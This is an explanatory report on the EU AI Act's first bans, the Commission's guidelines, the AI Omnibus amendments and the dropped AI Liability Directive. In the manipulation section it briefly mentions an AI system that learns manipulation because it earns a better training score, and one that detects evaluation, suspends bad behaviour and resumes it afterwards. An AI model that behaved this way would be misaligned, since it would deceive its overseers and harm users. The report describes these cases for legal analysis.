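# The EU AI Act from January to March 2025: the first bans, the dropped liability directive and the third draft code for general-purpose AI

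## What began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the politics around it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member state governments sit, agreed on it in December 2023. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. The first stage, on 2 February 2025, banned eight uses of AI and required organisations to see that their staff understand the AI they work with. In the same quarter, the Commission published its interpretation of the bans and announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for AI harm. A group of independent experts also released the third draft of a voluntary code for general-purpose AI models.

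The Act sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, have no obligations. Chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and generated content must carry a label. High-risk systems face much heavier requirements. Some are safety-relevant parts of products that the EU already regulates. Others are used in sensitive areas, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among them. Article 5 bans the uses in the highest risk category.

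General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, have their own rules. Under the Commission's working threshold, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also notify the Commission and meet extra safety and security requirements, because the Act treats such models as a possible source of systemic risk, meaning harm on a large scale.

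Most duties fall on providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use an AI system in their work. A provider based outside the EU falls under the Act once it sells there. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the main exemptions are for military and national security uses, systems built solely for scientific research, and private individuals using AI for themselves. Open-source systems are exempt from many of the rules but not from the bans.

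National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, including the bans. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the AI literacy duty, the eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities; fines, except for providers of general-purpose models |
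| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in sensitive areas (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The last three rows are the work of the AI Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026.

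### The bans and the literacy duty

As Article 5 stood in February 2025, it prohibited:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, with the same kind of result;
- social scoring, meaning rating people on their behaviour or character, where the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment;
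- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images from the internet or CCTV;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting individuals by biometric data to deduce their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their political, religious or philosophical views, or whether they belong to a trade union;
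- police use of live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public spaces, outside narrow exceptions such as the search for an abducted person.

Nearly every ban is conditional. The Danish digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains in its guide, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, that the bans concern specific situations in which someone puts an otherwise lawful AI system to a forbidden use. A company therefore can't clear a product once for all uses. Emotion-reading software may be lawful in a consumer game but illegal in a call centre that uses it to monitor its own workers. Much depends on how authorities interpret the conditions, so businesses wanted the Commission's guidelines early.

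The AI literacy duty in Article 4 is broader and much less strict. Providers and deployers must take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors, have a sufficient level of AI literacy. What counts as sufficient depends on what those people already know, what the system does and whom it affects. The duty applies regardless of the system's risk level, so it covers a small firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters as well as a bank with an automated credit model. The Act does not prescribe an exam, a certificate or a number of training hours.

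That leaves organisations with a lot of freedom but little certainty. In a note from the time, *EU AI Act Chapters I and II shall apply from 2 February*, the law firm Reed Smith complained that the Commission was itself "not yet quite ready", with both the guidelines and its material on literacy still to come. Another firm, Pillsbury, advised businesses to audit their systems against the bans, set up training programmes and question their AI suppliers.

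Within days, the Commission published a "living repository" of AI literacy practices, which the AI Office updates with examples of how organisations train people. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) places it within the AI Office's wider effort to support literacy. Copying a listed practice does not create a presumption that a company has met Article 4.

### Six months of bans without fines

The bans applied from 2 February 2025, but the Act's penalties did not start until 2 August. *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) sets out three tiers of maximum fines: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for breaches of certain other obligations, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information, whichever is higher in each case. The middle tier does not cover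 Article 4 on AI literacy, so any penalty for breaching that article depends on national law.

Supervisors were also missing, since member states had until 2 August 2025 to name them. Denmark moved faster than most, but its digital minister introduced the necessary bill on 26 February 2025, after the bans had begun to apply. In the accompanying statement, *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, Olsen (2025) proposed splitting the work among the digital agency, the data protection authority and the courts' administration. Poland missed the August deadline, and the legal expert Maria Dymitruk warned at the time that Polish companies might wrongly conclude that the rules did not bind them yet. DLA Piper (2025) saw uncertainty over how authorities would enforce the penalties even where enforcement bodies existed.

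So for half a year a company could break the Act's strictest rules and no authority could fine it under the Act. The legislators did this on purpose. Recital 179 of the Act's preamble says that the bans take full effect only once enforcement is in place, but justifies starting early by the seriousness of the risks and the effect the bans could have on other procedures, "such as in civil law".

The Commission built on the second reason in its February guidelines. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national law to implement it. The Commission argued that because the bans are clear prohibitions, people affected by a banned practice can invoke them before a national court and ask for an interim injunction, whether or not a regulator exists. In principle, a worker could have asked a judge in March 2025 to order an emotion-monitoring system switched off.

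This legal argument is fairly conventional and probably right, but it gave workers little protection. A worker has to know that the system exists and what it infers, and has to pay for a lawyer. The Act itself contains no right to compensation. The Commission's guidelines do not bind judges, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the point. In those months the bans probably had more effect on cautious companies, whose lawyers had a date and a future fine to plan around.

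### The quarter, and the push to simplify

The fortnightly *EU AI Act Newsletter*, which Risto Uuk writes for the Future of Life Institute, is a convenient record of these months. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies, and the newsletter's choice of stories reflects that concern. The dates below come from the newsletter itself. The contents come from MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter*, a directory that reproduces the opening of each issue.

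- **6 January (issue 68):** The experts drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose models have published a second draft, after 354 written submissions on the first.
- **20 January (69):** Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, argues that technology companies dominate the bodies writing Europe's AI standards.
- **3 February (70):** The bans have begun to apply, a week before a summit on AI in Paris.
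- **17 February (71):** The Commission has published guidelines on the bans and on what counts as an AI system, along with the literacy repository.
- **3 March (72):** The head of the AI Office confirms that the AI Act will be part of a coming package on digital rules.
- **17 March (73):** The third draft of the Code is out, and the Commission has adopted rules for a scientific panel to advise on enforcement.
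- **31 March (74):** Architects of the AI Act urge Brussels to halt what they call a "dangerous" watering down of the rules for large US technology companies.

Between issues 70 and 74, the focus shifted from putting the Act into effect to defending it. The best-remembered event was the AI Action Summit, which Follow ICT's *First Measures Of EU AI Act Take Effect* dates to 10 and 11 February. On the second day, US Vice President JD Vance told leaders that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He singled out the EU's rules on online platforms and data protection as burdens on American companies, and urged Europeans to approach AI with optimism rather than trepidation. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration. French President Emmanuel Macron, the summit's host, also wanted lighter European rules.

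The push to simplify EU rules began before that speech. EU leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in their Budapest Declaration of November 2024, according to a Fudan University history of the policy. The Competitiveness Compass, a Commission strategy, followed in late January 2025. Hogan Lovells links it to reports on Europe's economy by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, and reads it as an attempt to cut regulatory burdens while keeping appropriate safeguards. The Commission's 2025 work programme proposed to simplify overlaps between digital laws, including the AI Act, according to HSF Kramer. American pressure amplified the arguments of the Act's European critics, who already had a plan for simplification.

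At first the plan looked modest. On 19 February Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, said that the Act would go through a "fitness check" of EU digital law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act to be reviewed but no major changes expected* that Sioli said the aim was to simplify certain aspects for small and medium-sized companies, and described it as "a reflection that is taking place". She also told Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, that there would be no "big review" and that an assessment by the end of 2025 would probably focus on how the Act interacts with other laws. A Commission spokesperson could not confirm whether that meant reopening the text.

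Pressure grew over the following months, as Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML asked for delays of years. In July 2025 the Commission answered that there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". By mid-November, as Uuk noted in issue 90, observers expected it to propose delaying key parts of the Act by a year, and on 19 November it proposed a postponement. The European Commission's announcement, *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), presented the change as part of a drive to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies, and 35% for smaller ones, by the end of 2029.

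### What the AI Omnibus changed

The best argument for delay was that the European technical standards were late. High-risk systems have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight, and companies were supposed to show compliance mainly by following those standards. Enforcing the original date would have meant testing companies against standards that did not yet exist. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports the legislators' reasoning that delays to standards, national supervisors and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

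Opponents replied that "simplification" was a polite word for deregulation. A study for the Parliament's internal market committee supported them, finding that the Commission's digital package tended to weaken standards for data protection and the supervision of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of "deregulation"*. Late standards justify moving the high-risk dates, but not loosening the literacy duty, which never depended on a standard.

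Parliament took its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and approved the agreed text on 16 June. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that this text corresponds to the final act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply six days later.

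The law delayed the high-risk rules for sensitive areas by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12, to the fixed dates in the table above, as GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* confirms. It did not change the August 2026 start of the AI Office's powers.

It is less clear what happened to the literacy duty. The Commission had proposed to lift it from companies and have governments and the Commission encourage training instead. Digital Watch lists literacy among the provisions that the compromise adjusted. Yet *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, concludes that "nothing already in force was rolled back", and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* classifies the change as a requirement on organisations. Companies probably still have a duty, in altered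 form. These summaries do not establish how much it now requires, which depends on the wording of the amended Article 4.

The list of bans grew from eight to ten. Members of the Parliament had pushed for a prohibition on "nudifier" systems, which produce sexual images of real people. The new point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers selling, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Point (bb) covers the same acts for child sexual abuse material. Breaching either ban carries the top tier of fines. Providers must build in adequate technical safeguards before they market a system. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design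 and abuse detection as examples. The European Commission announced on 2 December 2026 that the bans had taken effect on schedule (*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

Enforcement of the original eight bans has been slow. The clearest activity is in Denmark, where the digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections concerning prohibited practices, in telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Completing the inspections does not mean that the agency found anyone breaking the law. No fine for a banned practice appears to have become public anywhere in the EU by early December 2026. Press coverage from October also suggests this. Twenty months after the bans began to apply, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)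 treated a case involving Anthropic and OpenAI, two developers of general-purpose models, as the first real test of the Act, and that case did not concern a banned use of AI.

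## How the Commission read the bans and the definition of an AI system

On 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, the European Commission approved its interpretation of them. Its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) run to about 135 pages and explain each ban in Article 5, with examples of what is and isn't prohibited. A 12-page companion, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), followed on 6 February. It matters as much, because the bans don't apply to software that doesn't count as an AI system.

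Both sets of guidelines were drafts because the Commission did not want to wait for translations into every official language. It noted in a cover document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), that the guidelines on the bans would apply only once formally adopted. The Commission adopted both sets on 29 July 2025, four days before the fines started.

Neither text is binding, even in its adopted form. A Commission official told reporters that the aim was "to provide legal certainty" for companies and supervisors, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. National authorities will probably follow the guidelines in most cases, and a company that relied on them would have a decent argument against a heavy fine.

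In paragraph 57 of its guidelines on the bans, the Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because breaches of Article 5 "interfere the most with the freedoms of others" and carry the highest fines. The reasoning about fines is familiar from criminal law, where nobody should face a severe penalty under a vague rule. But it is odd to cite the interference with freedoms, since a serious threat to people's freedom is normally a reason to read a protection broadly. The Commission also applies its rule inconsistently, giving "use", "emotion" and "workplace" wide meanings.

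### Manipulation, condition by condition

The ban on harmful manipulation applies only if four conditions hold at once.

The first is that someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Offering it free over the internet counts. Research and testing before release are exempt, so a developer may experiment in the laboratory with techniques that it could not lawfully put in a product. "Use" includes misuse, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it.

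Second, the system must deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to register, messages tailored to one person's weaknesses, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. No human has to intend the manipulation, since a system may learn it from training data or because it earns a better score in training. The Commission also mentions a system that detects when it is being evaluated, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Ordinary errors by a text generator generally fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards.

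Under the third condition, the technique must aim at or result in a "material distortion" of behaviour, meaning that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to decide something they otherwise would not have. To judge this, the Commission uses the "average consumer" of EU consumer law, a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and asks how an average member of the targeted group would react. Where the manipulation is personalised, an authority may consider the individual instead.

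Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should weigh its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the victims are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't qualify. It must also be plausible that the technique led to the behaviour and that the behaviour led to the harm. Events in a user's life that the provider could not have foreseen do not count.

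One of the Commission's examples meets all four conditions. A company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily, but it exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. They follow advice they would otherwise have ignored, which could cause a heart attack. If the company took no adequate precautions, the ban applies even though it did not intend the harm.

The harm condition excludes the most cases. The Commission gives the example of a shop that secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. It calls this manipulation, but the ban would probably not apply, because overpaying for a pair of shoes is hardly significant harm. Consumer law might apply, since it has no such threshold. Companion apps are a harder case. The ban covers an app with a human-like personality if it makes users emotionally dependent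 and puts them at risk of suicide, but not if it merely keeps them engaged. The two kinds of app may have nearly identical designs, and the provider may learn which it has built only after people have used it for months.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has the same harm threshold. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of an AI toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges.

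### Where the other lines run

**Social scoring.** The ban applies when a system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment. That treatment must either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. No proof of damage is needed, and singling people out for extra fraud inspections counts as unfavourable treatment. The ban covers companies as well as governments, and adding a human reviewer does not avoid it if the score still plays a sufficiently important role. For example, a welfare agency is banned from using a system that estimates the likelihood of fraud from claimants' ethnic origin or skin colour. The ban does not normally cover a lender that assesses creditworthiness from relevant financial data, under laws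 that specify which data it may use.

**Crime prediction.** Police may not use AI to predict that a person will offend based solely on a profile or personality traits. They may use it to support a human assessment that rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the ban also does not cover forecasts about places, companies or administrative offences. The ban can apply to a bank that screens customers because anti-money-laundering law requires it. The permitted police tools for assessing individuals count as high-risk, though the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for them.

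**Scraping of facial images.** The ban covers indiscriminate collection of facial images for recognition databases, whether or not it causes harm. Respecting a website's opt-out file does not make the collection targeted, and posting a selfie does not mean agreeing to be in a facial recognition database. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the Commission excludes voice samples and collections of faces that developers use to train models without identifying anyone. The training exception needs watching because a collection made for training may later be used for recognition.

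The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and educational institutions, where people can't easily refuse. The Commission limits it to inferences from biometric data such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't cover software that judges mood from the wording of an email. The Commission also treats fatigue and illness as physical states, not emotions. It otherwise reads the ban broadly. The workplace includes virtual ones, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes the protection as running "from recruitment to dismissal".

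**Live facial recognition by police.** The Act bans police from using real-time remote identification in publicly accessible places, for instance using cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people, unless an exception applies. Companies may still develop and sell the systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* points out. Checking that a person is who they claim to be does not count as remote identification, and searching recorded footage later falls under separate rules. The exceptions cover searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes, imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and suspects of listed serious offences. To rely on one, police need a national law that permits it, an impact assessment and, as a rule, prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

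### One call centre, two answers

A bank's call centre might buy software that analyses voices during calls. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* describes a hypothetical customer who rings about an unfamiliar transaction, speaking fast in a shaky voice. The software labels the caller "frustrated" and prompts the employee to calm things down. It could just as easily score the employee's tone.

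The bank's use of the software on its employee meets every condition of the ban on inferring emotions at work. The software is an AI system because it learned from recordings to associate sounds with moods, and the bank is its deployer. It infers emotions such as anger or stress from the employee's voice, which is biometric data. Coaching staff to sound friendlier is not one of the exempt medical or safety purposes. The bank is therefore breaking the law even if the supplier's contract forbids this use. The supplier may not know what the bank is doing, but the European Commission expects it to prohibit such use in its terms and to act once it learns of the misuse.

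The analysis for the customer is the same until the last step, where the emotion ban does not protect them because they are not workers. The software still counts as high-risk, data protection law governs the recordings, and the bank has to consider the manipulation ban. Using a caller's fear to calm them down, with their knowledge, is close to the Commission's example of lawful persuasion, but secretly using it to sell them a ruinous loan could meet all four conditions of the manipulation ban.

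So it is illegal for the bank to use the program to analyse the employee's emotions, but potentially legal to use it on the customer in the same call. The bank would have to separate the two voices and switch off the analysis of its staff. It could still score employees by how much calmer their customers sound at the end of a call. The ban probably doesn't cover this, because the bank infers no employee's emotion, though employees may feel much the same pressure to act cheerful.

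### What counts as an AI system

All of this assumes that the software is an AI system. The European Commission divides the Act's definition into seven elements:

1. The system is machine-based.
2. It operates with some degree of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
4. It pursues explicit or implicit objectives.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Those outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
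7. The outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

Most elements of the definition exclude very little software. The Act says only that a system "may" adapt, so adaptation is optional. A program has enough autonomy if it takes manual input and produces a result that no human specified exactly. Almost any business software runs on a machine, has an objective and affects something. The fifth element, inference, therefore has to distinguish AI from other software.

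Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a finished model on an input to produce an output, such as "spam" or "not spam". The Commission uses the word more broadly, to include the building phase, in which developers derive the model itself. Two families of techniques qualify. In machine learning, a system finds patterns in data. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, it reasons from facts and rules that human experts have encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did.

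The preamble to the Act says the definition should not cover simpler traditional software or systems that only execute rules written by people. The Commission turned this into four exclusions.

| Excluded software | Example | The Commission's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up weather simulations | It can infer, but does not go beyond "basic data processing" |
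| Basic data processing | Spreadsheets, database filters, sales dashboards | It follows fixed human instructions |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches possible moves | It applies predefined rules instead of learning from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | A basic statistical rule performs as well |

Only the second row is easy to defend. The Commission's first exclusion, for example, mentions logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. To estimate the probability p that a borrower will default, the method computes p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is a weighted sum of facts such as income and debt. The computer fits the weights to data on past borrowers whose outcomes are known, which is supervised learning as the Commission describes it a few pages earlier. A neural network with a single output unit and no hidden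 layers computes the same formula, so a developer could describe the same program as either a traditional method or a very small neural network.

The scope of the first exclusion is unclear. It could cover every logistic regression, or only systems that make such methods run faster. The difference matters for lenders because the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk.

The chess example is also inconsistent. The Commission excludes a program that searches through moves and evaluates positions by fixed rules, but lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that count as AI.

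The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) criticised the Commission's reasoning as well as its conclusions. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objected that the Commission excludes some models while admitting that they can infer, although inference is supposed to be the test. It also called it "bizarre" that long-established use may indicate basic data processing. A supervisor cannot tell how a technique affects a benefit claimant from how long people have used it. The techniques that meet this criterion will also change over time, as today's neural networks become long established.

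The ICCL has the stronger argument, though the Commission did need to limit the definition somehow. The preamble required it to leave out traditional software, and without some limit the literacy duty would extend to people who use ordinary spreadsheets. But the Act's risk categories are a better filter. The Commission itself says they leave the vast majority of AI systems without regulatory requirements. Excluding simple models from the definition therefore saves little work where their use is harmless, and it removes protection that people need where the models are used for welfare or credit decisions.

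### Who asked for what

The Commission consulted on the bans and the definition for four weeks in November and December 2024, in English only. CEPS, a Brussels think tank under contract to the Commission, analysed the 88 questions and nearly 400 replies in *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025). Industry organisations, AI providers and deployers sent 47.2% of the replies, civil society organisations 14.1%, and individual citizens 5.74%, or about 22 people. Nobody replied from Bulgaria, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania or Malta.

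CEPS itself warns that the sample is skewed and may not represent those whom AI affects most. Respondents chose themselves, and a trade association counted as much as a single firm. The replies can therefore show which words confused specialists and which products companies worried about, but not what Europeans think of emotion recognition or even what most companies think. The "strong consensus" CEPS found for clearer guidelines also deserves some caution, because the questionnaire prompted people to name parts of the law that needed clarification.

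Businesses mainly wanted to know what they could safely do. They feared that the definition would catch traditional software, and asked for concrete examples and thresholds, especially in marketing. FEDMA's *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024), a draft reply from the data and marketing industry, proposed separating dynamic, learning-based and non-deterministic AI from static, hard-coded rules. That is tidier than the Commission's answer but also flawed, because many trained models give the same output every time for the same input. The best argument for the business side is that, in fairness, a company facing the Act's highest fines should be able to tell in advance whether it is breaking the law. The Commission gave businesses many examples, but warned that these are merely indicative and that each case needs its own assessment.

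Rights groups wanted wider bans and fewer gaps. CAIDP Europe, which campaigns on AI policy, asked the Commission to cover private companies explicitly and to recognise "dark patterns" (interface tricks that steer users) as manipulation. It largely got both, although the ban covers dark patterns only where they are likely to cause significant harm.

Their more serious objection was that the exceptions for police and migration control are too wide, and the guidelines partly support it. A private firm working for an intelligence agency may run live facial recognition in public, because national security is outside the Act. The ban on emotion recognition covers only work and education, so it does not stop border guards from using software that is supposed to detect nervous travellers. However, the European Commission confirms that the Act covers the EU agencies Europol and Frontex, and says that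 the social scoring ban may apply to a system that watches people in refugee camps and rates how likely they are to abscond. Supporters of the police exceptions can point to abducted children and imminent attacks, where a few hours matter. Such cases are a good argument for a narrow exception with a judge involved, but a much weaker one for leaving border control out of the emotion recognition ban.

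Lawyers complained more about the drafting than about the policy. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found that the Act leaves "many unanswered questions" about the definition of an AI system, which its preamble doesn't fully resolve. heise online's *AI Act in practice* described how companies and public bodies struggle to tell prohibited practices from merely high-risk ones.

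### What a court could settle

The EU Court of Justice could settle some of these disputes, because they are about what the Act means. It could decide whether supervisors should read the bans narrowly, as in paragraph 57, or in the light of the rights they protect. It could also reject the age of a technique as a test for AI, and rule on whether the emotion ban covers only systems that use biometric data. The Commission inferred that limit from other parts of the Act, but Article 5 refers simply to AI systems that infer emotions. If the Court read that literally, software that infers employees' moods from their emails would be illegal.

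The word "solely" in the crime prediction ban is another candidate. An officer who approves every score without thinking is only nominally involved. The Court held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law, even when a different organisation takes the final step. If the Court reasoned the same way here, a nominal human check would not exempt a police tool from the ban.

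Other disagreements are about what the law should be. Courts can't treat a bank's customers as its employees by reinterpreting "workplace", or remove the police exceptions just because they find them too generous. Changing an exception would be up to the Parliament and the Council, unless the Court found that the exception violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

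## Why the AI Liability Directive was dropped, and the case for keeping it

The AI Act contains no right to compensation, so people harmed by an AI system have to sue in the civil courts, mostly under national law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two laws to make such claims easier to win. One became the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. It makes producers liable for defective products, now including software, without proof of fault. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims that do depend on fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

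### What a victim has to prove

Someone who sues over an injury usually has to prove that they suffered damage, that the defendant did something wrong, and that the wrong caused the damage. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) argued that AI can make proving this "excessively difficult, if not impossible", because the human mistake leads to the harm through an opaque system. A claimant might have to show that a particular flaw in the training data produced a particular output, when the company holds the records.

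The proposal had two remedies. One was court-ordered disclosure of evidence, for high-risk systems only:

1. The victim asks the provider or deployer for evidence about the system, and the company refuses.
2. The victim goes to court with enough facts to make a claim plausible. They can do this before suing anyone, which helps if they don't yet know who was at fault.
3. The court orders the company to hand over what is necessary and proportionate. It can limit who sees trade secrets, and can order the company to preserve evidence.
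4. If a company that is already a defendant disobeys, the court presumes that it breached the duty in question. The company may still prove otherwise.

The other remedy was a rebuttable presumption of causation, under which the court would assume a causal link until the defendant disproved it. The presumption covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. To benefit from it, a claimant had to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage. A provider's failure to file a document with an authority would not have been enough in a personal injury case.

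Against the provider of a high-risk system, only breaches of certain AI Act requirements, such as those on training data and human oversight, could trigger the presumption. It did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link. For systems that were not high-risk, it applied only if the court found that the link was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

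This is much weaker than reversing the burden of proof, which the Commission rejected because it feared discouraging innovation. Some campaigners wanted the reversal. One told Euronews (2024) that consumers should have to prove only that they suffered damage and that an AI system was involved.

### A rejected job applicant under three sets of rules

Recruitment was a common example of the claims the directive would have made easier, as in Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025). Suppose a woman applies for an engineering job, and the employer's AI system gives her CV a low score and rejects her automatically. The supplier trained the system on ten years of hiring decisions at firms that mostly hired men. She has lost a salary, but nobody has injured her or damaged her property.

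Under the proposal, she would first ask the employer and the supplier for their records. If they refused, she could go to court, perhaps with evidence that she met every listed requirement and that the system had turned down other women with similar CVs. The court could order the supplier to disclose how it had chosen and checked its training data. If the data fell short of the AI Act's quality criteria and this was reasonably likely to have affected her score, the court would presume that it had. The employer could be at fault too. The European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links between the proposal for AI Liability* (2024) mentions the case of an employer who ignores the instructions on what applicant data to enter. She would still have to prove that the low score was the reason she didn't get the job. If forty people applied, a fair system might also have rejected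 her.

The proposal also had a large gap, because it excluded damage from a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account. An applicant might have had no claim under it if a recruiter had glanced at her score and clicked "reject". In the Council of the EU's *Comments from Member States* (2024), Belgium objected that this invited companies to have people rubber-stamp the machine's output. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), thought that judges could have narrowed the exclusion by following the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. They might have done so, but applicants could not have been sure of it.

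**Under the revised Product Liability Directive**, she would almost certainly get nothing, even with perfect evidence. She would not need to prove fault, and the directive has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. But it compensates people only for death, damage to health, damage to property not used exclusively for work, loss of non-professional data, and losses that follow from these. The European Commission confirmed that the directive does not cover discrimination or purely economic loss. She also could not use it against the employer, which did not make the software.

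**National law alone** helps her more than the debate in Brussels suggested, at least against the employer. EU equality directives already require national courts to shift the burden of proof in employment cases. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The EU Court of Justice has also held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on fault. In its comments to the Council of the EU, Czechia asked how the new presumption would fit with discrimination rules that already adjust the burden of proof, and whether the proposal covered such claims at all.

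She would have difficulty getting those first facts. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a judge may count it against the employer if it refuses to disclose anything. Her position against the supplier is worse, because she would normally have to prove both its fault and the causal link. Some countries' laws also make it hard to recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence. The proposal would therefore have helped her mainly by giving her access to evidence and a better claim against the supplier.

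### From Voss's timetable to the Official Journal

Parliament and the Council largely set the proposal aside while they negotiated the AI Act. Work resumed in July 2024, when the Commission sent them an updated text. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee led the work, with Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, as rapporteur. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, records that Voss planned to publish a draft report on 4 June 2025, followed by a committee vote in January 2026 and a plenary vote in February.

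The internal market committee (IMCO) only had to give an opinion. But its rapporteur, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, recommended rejecting the proposal in a draft published on 31 January 2025, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 10 February 2025* (2025).

The European Commission published its work programme on 11 February. The annex, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), listed 37 proposals that the Commission planned to withdraw within six months. The Commission's reason for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive was "no foreseeable agreement", and it said it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič called the list an invitation to debate. Kroet (2025), in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, reported that the Commission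 might keep a proposal if the co-legislators promised to work extensively on it.

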